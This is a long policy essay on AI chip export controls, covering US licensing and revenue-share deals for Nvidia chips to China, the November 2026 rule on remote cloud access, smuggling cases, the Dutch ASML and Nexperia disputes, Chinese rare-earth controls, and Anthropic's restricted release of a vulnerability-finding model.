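In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told its investors that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

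The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state, and the export control statute bars the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government might call its percentage of chip revenue a voluntary charge for a service, but the Supreme Court has been strict about such charges. In 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports because exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much they use a harbour. Chip revenue is likewise a poor measure of any service the government provides to the exporter.

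The government's better reply was that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China isn't exported from any American state. It is hard to know whether a court would have agreed, because a court can't rule until someone sues. The companies that paid had the clearest standing to sue, but they had agreed to the deal because they wanted the sales.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and that the government would take a larger share than before, 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for approval, which include independent testing in the United States and checks by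 the buyers on their own customers. Shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what American customers buy for use in the United States.

This time the government used a more familiar legal form, the import tariff. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the 25%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Import tariffs are constitutional if Congress has authorised them. But the detour weakens the old reply, because a chip sent from Taiwan to China through the United States is exported from an American state. The tariff also exempted chips for American data centres, so it fell mainly on chips that were about to leave again. A court could reasonably see that as a tax on exports.

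The deal is also hard to reconcile with the reason for the controls, because a payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous. So is the limit on volume, which lets China have more chips whenever Americans buy more. The administration defended the deal as industrial policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Selling an older chip to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology is a coherent strategy, though not a safety policy.

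### The rule of November 2026

By 2026 the biggest gap in the controls was rented computing. A Chinese company couldn't buy the best chips, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy them and rent the company access over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives too much computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through an office in Singapore. The embargoed group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS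 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million TPP. About 760 Nvidia H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, would reach it, which is close to the 750 that TechCrunch reported. It takes only about 330 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. The number will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, 760 H100s would need just over a year to do the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the European Union's extra duties begin. The low threshold makes it harder to split a large training run among many small suppliers, which is also why BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that work as one. But the threshold also covers companies that only want to run an existing model for their customers. WilmerHale's *US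 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

The rule has one exception for ordinary business, which covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. A Chinese online shop can rent any number of chips in Thailand to decide which shoes to show a customer, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions about the shoes.

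#### Checking the customer's customer

A chip seller must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a violation. An operator that refuses to answer, even to protect its customers' privacy, will therefore struggle to buy chips.

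The checks extend beyond direct customers. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this includes renting to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a Vietnamese start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a bank in Shanghai, the Malaysian operator needs to know about the bank.

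The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If an operator starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. The American government therefore claims a say in how a chip is used for as long as it is in use, although it still has no way to switch the chip off. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to operators that are refused a licence, or how BIS will choose among applicants.

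#### Five more countries

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as it already did for roughly 40 other countries. It considers the risk of diversion, meaning illegal resale to China, higher than normal in these five. American companies there, including cloud companies, are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports, but local companies need licences.

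The exemption for American-owned data centres is partly justified, because the United States can prosecute an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. It is also limited, since these data centres still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. But if the concern is where the chips end up, a Malaysian company with an excellent record should be able to earn the same treatment, and the rule gives it no way to do so.

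The United Arab Emirates has better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve the application. The Emirates' 2025 promise to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it wanted to build at home may have helped it get these terms.

Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is for a data centre unless they can show otherwise, and the rule also makes this harder to show when BIS hasn't approved the chip's designer. BIS had reason to worry, because TSMC had unknowingly made parts for Huawei's AI chips on an order from another Chinese company. But the new wording also affects designers in friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved.

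The rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its three tiers and its control on model weights, so most countries avoided the planned quotas. However, the Commerce Secretary can add any of them to the list of five, and need only consult the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser first. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide.

#### Whether BIS had the power to do it

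BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have let it control access to chips through the cloud. Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The agency may not have been eager to test the question. Its own announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

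BIS's claim about the past is worse. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that this always covered a Chinese company that rented most of a foreign data centre's computing power, and it invites violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that had been in force for three years without anyone noticing. In those years, companies built data centres across Southeast Asia on the understanding that renting was legal. Even if the ban is justified, they couldn't have obeyed it before the government told them about it.

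### What China has managed to get

Chinese developers can buy American chips under licence, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Only the licensed sales leave good records, and even those are hard to interpret. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's accounts then showed $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, but that figure covers the H200's whole product family.

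Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. The press estimate of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, those chips would cost $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

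The Chinese government seems to have held back more H200s than the American government. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but didn't explain why.

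American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That might be a minimum of 5,000 or 6,000 chips, from a single case. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They inferred this from indirect evidence, and the range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or had made the controls ineffective.

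The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access to chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats these figures from a Nikkei Asia report and does not give the method behind them. If the projection is right, and if Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity under the new rule and replaced none of it, China would lose a quarter of its total. The real loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and some suppliers will evade the rule.

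The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell exports to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group as companies that had used the chips. But a chip rented in Malaysia should leave the same pattern as one smuggled into China, so the patterns can't show that anybody broke the law.

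If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwells, the export controls failed to keep those chips out of its hands, but China also still needed American chips for its best work. Closing the gaps in the controls would then matter more than sceptics think. They often cite K3 as proof that the controls don't work, because China built a strong model anyway.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and is suspected of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Renting to Chinese companies was legal on the usual reading of the rules, but physically diverting chips to China would not have been. An outsider who learns that a Chinese developer used Megaspeed's chips can't tell whether the chips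 were rented out or diverted without knowing where they are.

The case became a scandal in November, when reports appeared that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of contact with a Chinese spy agency. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he testified behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China but had not specifically said he believed they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). According to the headline of Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), though, he admitted that Nvidia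 chips ended up there.

Two days later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). The Justice Department has reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy. Nobody has published a count of the chips Megaspeed diverted, if it diverted any. A Republican senator has demanded that the Commerce Department release its letters to Nvidia, which might clarify what the company knew.

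#### Chinese chips

China's own chip supply is growing, but not fast enough to replace Nvidia soon. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, reported a monthly capacity of 1.12 million wafers at the end of September, up about 10% in a year, according to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper. That total includes simple chips for cars and appliances. The newspaper quotes an industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines are the remaining bottleneck. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips in 2027, but Singh reports that other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

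Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the view that China no longer needs American chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because it has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill.

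### Safety, military advantage and money

The November rule's stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American-based computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it for keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands and protecting "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). These aims differ, because a government worried about ill intentions would look at what each buyer means to do, while one protecting a lead has to hold back harmless Chinese developers as well, perhaps the most talented first.

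The controls have a real military purpose, but it extends beyond weapons. Bradford and colleagues point out that the chips in a new phone are far more advanced than those in America's latest stealth fighter, which uses a design about twenty years old. Refusing China the newest accelerators therefore does little to its existing weapons, but it matters for the capabilities AI might add, such as faster intelligence analysis or automated hacking. Those uses are hard to separate from civilian research on the same models.

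These rules hardly address safety in the narrower sense of preventing AI that is dangerous no matter who builds it. A Chinese developer can't get chips by letting inspectors watch its training runs, and an American developer doesn't need BIS's permission to train a larger and riskier model in the United States. Even if the controls give American developers time to be careful, they don't require anyone to use it that way. As a safety regime, they would clearly fail the test of equal application.

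The United States could answer that it never promised equality. It aims to keep a military rival from getting stronger, and no country has to sell its rival the means to do so. That is a good defence of refusing to sell China chips made with American technology, if the government means it, but the 25% tariff puts that in doubt. The defence doesn't extend to Malaysia, which isn't America's enemy and may not share its view of China. Malaysian data-centre companies have no reason to obey except that they need more chips. When BIS tells them whose money they may take and what they must find out about their customers, it is governing them, and it needs some authority that they could recognise.

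### What say everyone else had

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Foreign governments and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. A company that fails to get a licence from BIS can appeal to the under secretary who runs it, but the export control statute excludes most of the court review that Americans can ordinarily use against other agencies. A government that thinks its country shouldn't be on the list can't appeal at all.

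China opposed the rule the day after its release. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and promised unspecified countermeasures. China had already challenged the original controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States had replied that the organisation wasn't the place to settle questions of national security. China's objection has some force where third countries are concerned, but China isn't defending free trade in chips either, since it is itself holding back imports of H200s.

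Malaysia, Singapore and the others are less able to object, because their data centres need the chips. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. When BIS decides on a licence, it will also consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate. Malaysia had started to adapt before the rule came out. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of such chips and their power use. Singapore said in 2025 that it had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it wouldn't let companies use Singapore to get around them. It had already charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

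Foreign protest helped to stop the Diffusion Rule, but close American allies and the chip industry were among those protesting. The Emirates got their terms by bargaining, and had a great deal of money to offer. Brazil could ask for similar terms, but only as a favour.

Congress can call BIS to account, and has been doing so energetically. Its members have questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a $25 million donation that the White House had solicited from Nvidia for its new ballroom, and deleted messages between him and the president. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let him put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump wrote that day that if Congress found nothing, it should stop and let Huang get on with growing Nvidia.

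More hearings are likely after the Democrats take control in January 2027, and a senior Republican expects support from both parties for new legislation on chip exports. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, has said the administration will tighten the controls if it confirms that the most advanced chips reached China. All of this puts pressure on BIS to refuse more licences. No member of Congress represents a Malaysian operator that loses its chips by mistake, or would lose a vote over it.

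## The Netherlands, China and the power to answer back

Unlike a Malaysian data-centre company, the Netherlands and China can withhold things the United States badly needs. Every leading chip factory depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. Both governments have used this leverage, and in 2025 they clashed over Nexperia, a Dutch chip company with a Chinese owner.

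### Who decides what ASML may sell

The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on a list of sensitive goods to control. The list includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but each member decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

During Donald Trump's first term, a Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine. It contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the licence lapsed and the machine never shipped, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. The Dutch have allowed no EUV machines to go to China since 2019.

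The decision was legally Dutch. Because the assessment was secret, the Chinese customer couldn't answer it, and outsiders can't tell whether it persuaded the Dutch or merely gave them a respectable reason to yield.

The Dutch government acted more openly in March 2023. After an agreement with the United States and Japan, it announced national controls on ASML's second-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable of these print through a film of water, a technique called immersion. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the three-country agreement a political success, built on long technical consultations and a clear security case. But neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China in its rules, and neither fully matched the American rules. For example, they didn't bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

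The European Union had little part in this. It runs trade policy, but national security belongs to its member states, and there is no EU licensing authority. Bradford and colleagues point out that if China challenged the Dutch controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Commission would have to defend a decision it hadn't made. Dutch leaders insisted that they had made the decision at the right level.

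In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its rules to two older immersion machines, taking over their licensing from the United States. It recovered this authority by adopting controls close to the ones the Americans wanted, so the change mattered more to the Dutch government than to Chinese buyers.

#### The bill to bind allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would leave the Dutch less room to set their own export controls. It would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed its own through the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House committee's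 version gives them 240 days, but Amuse on X reports that it forbids the administration to accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress hasn't passed the package yet, but it has passed one every year for half a century. An earlier draft of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the provision so that ASML would need American permission instead.

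Servicing gives a holder power over machines it has already sold, as it did for the invented pump company Valmer. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each of these wafers work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. This is expensive, but it still produces AI chips, and the bill's backers fairly complain that the existing controls allow it.

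The bill also reaches far beyond AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs new DUV machines to make more. The bill's purpose is partly strategic and partly commercial. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) begins with AI's effect on military affairs and the balance of power. The Senate sponsors' announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), promises to "level the global playing field" for American technology. American toolmakers that have to give up Chinese customers would naturally want ASML to give them up too.

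Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. His government prefers to judge licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's controls had no leaks. The claim about leaks doesn't answer the bill's backers, who object mainly to machines that ASML sold legally.

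His first point is stronger. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego and has designed its machines around American parts, but, like TSMC, it would face a condition that didn't exist when it became dependent on them. The Dutch also have a financial interest, since China supplied 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Dutch voters can at least vote out a minister who licenses too much or too little, and they have no such power over Congress.

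### The Dutch take charge of Nexperia

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips that often cost a few cents each and do jobs such as switching a car's lights. They aren't used to train AI models, but the case matters because a government took control of a foreign-owned supplier, and a government that hosts an AI chokepoint might one day want to do the same.

The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. This let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year, though ordinary production could continue.

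The government justified its action by alleging "serious governance shortcomings" at the company and a threat to crucial technological knowledge on Dutch and European soil, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. The chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was accused of a conflict of interest and of trying to dismiss three non-Chinese managers who had opposed him.

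Some of Nexperia's own executives had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes over how companies are run. On 1 October it suspended Zhang. A week later it put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an outside manager and appointed an independent director with a deciding vote. The court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, and the complaints about Zhang could be true whatever the Americans wanted.

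#### The shortage

On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company makes many of its chips in Europe but sends about 70% of those to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, to be cut up and packaged. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production too. Late in the month, Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese side had not paid for them.

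Karremans had invoked a law against shortages, but his decision helped to cause one within weeks. China began to exempt civilian orders in November, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th.

The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, although Cybernews describes control as having returned to China. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) reports that the court's measures, which removed the Chinese directors and most of Wingtech's voting rights, are still in force. The court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. Nexperia is now claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries, alleging that they built a separate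 supply chain to compete with it, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

Each side has also won orders from its own country's courts. On 2 November 2026 a court in Dongguan barred several of Nexperia's managers and entities from selling its shares or intellectual property. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers are nevertheless sounding out investors. A buyer could end up with shares whose ownership only one of the two countries recognises.

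#### Were the Dutch entitled to intervene?

The court has a better claim to intervene than the minister. The Enterprise Chamber regularly suspends directors of Dutch-owned companies under the same law, so it came close to treating Wingtech as it would a Dutch owner. Anyone who buys a Dutch company also accepts Dutch company law. The court heard both sides in October 2025 and published its reasons, and Wingtech can appeal.

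Karremans used exceptional powers against an owner who had no chance to argue first, and his government didn't announce it for nearly two weeks. Secrecy might have been necessary if Zhang was about to move technology abroad. But the court was able to suspend Zhang within a day, so it is unclear what the minister's order added. Its best justification is that a company-law court protects the company, while a minister may also have to protect customers who depend on it. Those customers would probably have been better off if Karremans had first worked out what China could do in Dongguan.

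China's export ban is harder to justify, although it got results. China had a complaint against the Dutch government on behalf of a Chinese investor, but the ban hurt workers at a Mexican car factory.

### China's rules on rare earths

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot.

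On 9 October 2025, ten days after the American rule that caught Nexperia, China announced much broader controls. They added five more elements and, for the first time, covered foreign products, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. A magnet maker in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain magnets to Japan if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value, or €1 in a €1,000 batch. Chinese refining technology could also trigger the rule. China planned to refuse licences to foreign military users and to review case by case any orders connected with advanced chips or with AI that had military potential. It exempted humanitarian uses such as emergency medicine.

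The 0.1% threshold attracted a lot of attention, but the American foreign direct product rule has no minimum value. Both rules make a foreign company ask another country's government for permission because of something that country once contributed.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The truce also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of American soybeans.

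On 9 November 2026, one day before the one-year suspension of the controls was due to lapse, China extended it, but only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that it did so while negotiating a longer-lasting deal with Washington. The United States extended some of its own concessions but complained that China hadn't fully kept its promises on minerals.

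A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January. China imposed the ban in December 2024, and many observers saw it as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 have stayed in force, as has China's ban on selling such materials to American military users.

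### If one state may withhold chips, may another withhold minerals?

The United States defends its chip controls by arguing that no country has to sell a military rival the means to get stronger. China can make nearly the same argument about its rare earths, since they go into American missiles and fighter jets and it regards the United States as a threat. If each state may judge its own security, China's refusal to sell needs no more justification than America's.

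If building something gives a state the right to withhold it, China's claim to its refined rare earths is at least as direct as the United States' claim to chips. Other countries have rare-earth deposits, and China's hold comes mainly from refineries that it spent decades building, while others were glad to leave it the pollution. The United States controls chips that a Taiwanese company makes on Dutch machines. The argument that somebody invented the chips, whereas the minerals were in the ground, therefore helps the United States less than it seems to.

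Another reply is that American controls come from an elected government, which matters a lot by Buchanan and Keohane's standards. It gives an American exporter more reason to accept Washington's rules than a Chinese exporter has to accept Beijing's. But the German magnet maker has no vote in either country, so American elections give it no more reason to obey Washington than Beijing.

A better reply is to judge the controls by their purpose. In November, China traded away its October controls for tariff relief and the suspension of an American blacklist rule. If the metals were too dangerous to export in October, they were still too dangerous after the truce. But the United States also sold licences for a share of the revenue and put its own blacklist rule into the same bargain. By this standard, the strongest Chinese measure is the refusal to supply American military users, which stayed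 in force during the truce. The strongest American measure is the refusal to sell China the newest chips, which has lasted through every deal so far.

China's other argument is that it was only responding to what the United States did first. International law lets a wronged state take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop. They must be proportionate and aimed at the wrongdoer. Even if the American chip controls are illegal, which no court has decided, that wouldn't entitle China to regulate a sale from Germany to Japan.

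In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths at the WTO. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource, and it lost in 2014. It didn't invoke the trade rules' separate exception for national security. In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether there is an emergency serious enough for that exception. The United States disagrees and says each state is the only judge of its own security. If it is right, nobody can review China's mineral controls either. American officials can't consistently claim that freedom for their controls on chips and then invoke the trade rules when China claims it for controls on dysprosium.

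Bradford and colleagues show that the United States, China and the EU use the same basic tools differently, although their reasons for using them appear at first to be the same. American companies lobby hard against export controls, while Chinese companies mostly comply once their government has set a policy. That makes American controls leakier and also easier to contest.

So the symmetry argument largely succeeds for direct sales between rivals, and either may refuse to arm the other. It doesn't give either of them authority over companies in third countries, and it supports refusing to supply a rival's missile factories much more strongly than threatening its supply of car parts. It would also permit a real safety rule, provided that the state enforcing it would accept the same rule from its rival. If the United States denied chips to any laboratory that refused inspection of its largest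 training runs, including American laboratories, it could hardly object to China denying magnets on the same condition.

### Restraint out of fear

The truce of 2025 shows that each country can make the other back down, at least for a while. Such deterrence may keep the peace for years, whether or not either country has a right to carry out its threat.

Deterrence can limit an overbearing holder when no court will. The Netherlands suspended its order after seven weeks, and the United States shelved a rule that would have covered thousands of foreign companies. But deterrence would restrain a justified control equally. Suppose American officials stopped a Chinese laboratory's chip supply because they had good evidence that it was about to start a catastrophic training run. China could threaten American carmakers with a magnet shortage, and Washington might give way even though it was right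 about the danger.

The power to answer back isn't reliable either. On 16 November, a week after China extended the rare-earth truce, the United States published its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. China promised countermeasures, but eight days later it extended the pause on its gallium ban. Perhaps it was saving the threat for the January talks. The threats also lose force as each side finds other suppliers. Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article.

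Deterrence protects only those able and willing to do damage. The Netherlands could in theory answer the MATCH Act by withholding ASML's machines from American chip factories, but ASML needs its American parts and the country relies on the United States for its defence. The French trade minister has said that all the European Union's instruments remain available, including a 2023 law for retaliating against economic coercion, but that Paris wouldn't "react impulsively". The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

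## Companies that decide whom to serve

A company can close a chokepoint without any government telling it to. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but allowed only organisations it had chosen to use it. Nolan (2026) reported that the company restricted access because it worried the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Companies have also turned customers away because of their ownership or how they were using the product. One Microsoft user reportedly lost his email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. The longest of these disputes is between Anthropic and the American military.

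### Who got Mythos first

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is very good at understanding and changing complicated software, which also makes it good at finding flaws. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding them, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Attackers could use these to break in unless defenders fixed them first. Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing and meant it to give defenders a head start.

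According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than fifteen countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care.

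Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) bases admission on whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because if a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux can install the fix. But this approach does nothing for a hospital whose flaws are in software that only it uses, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need tools like this.

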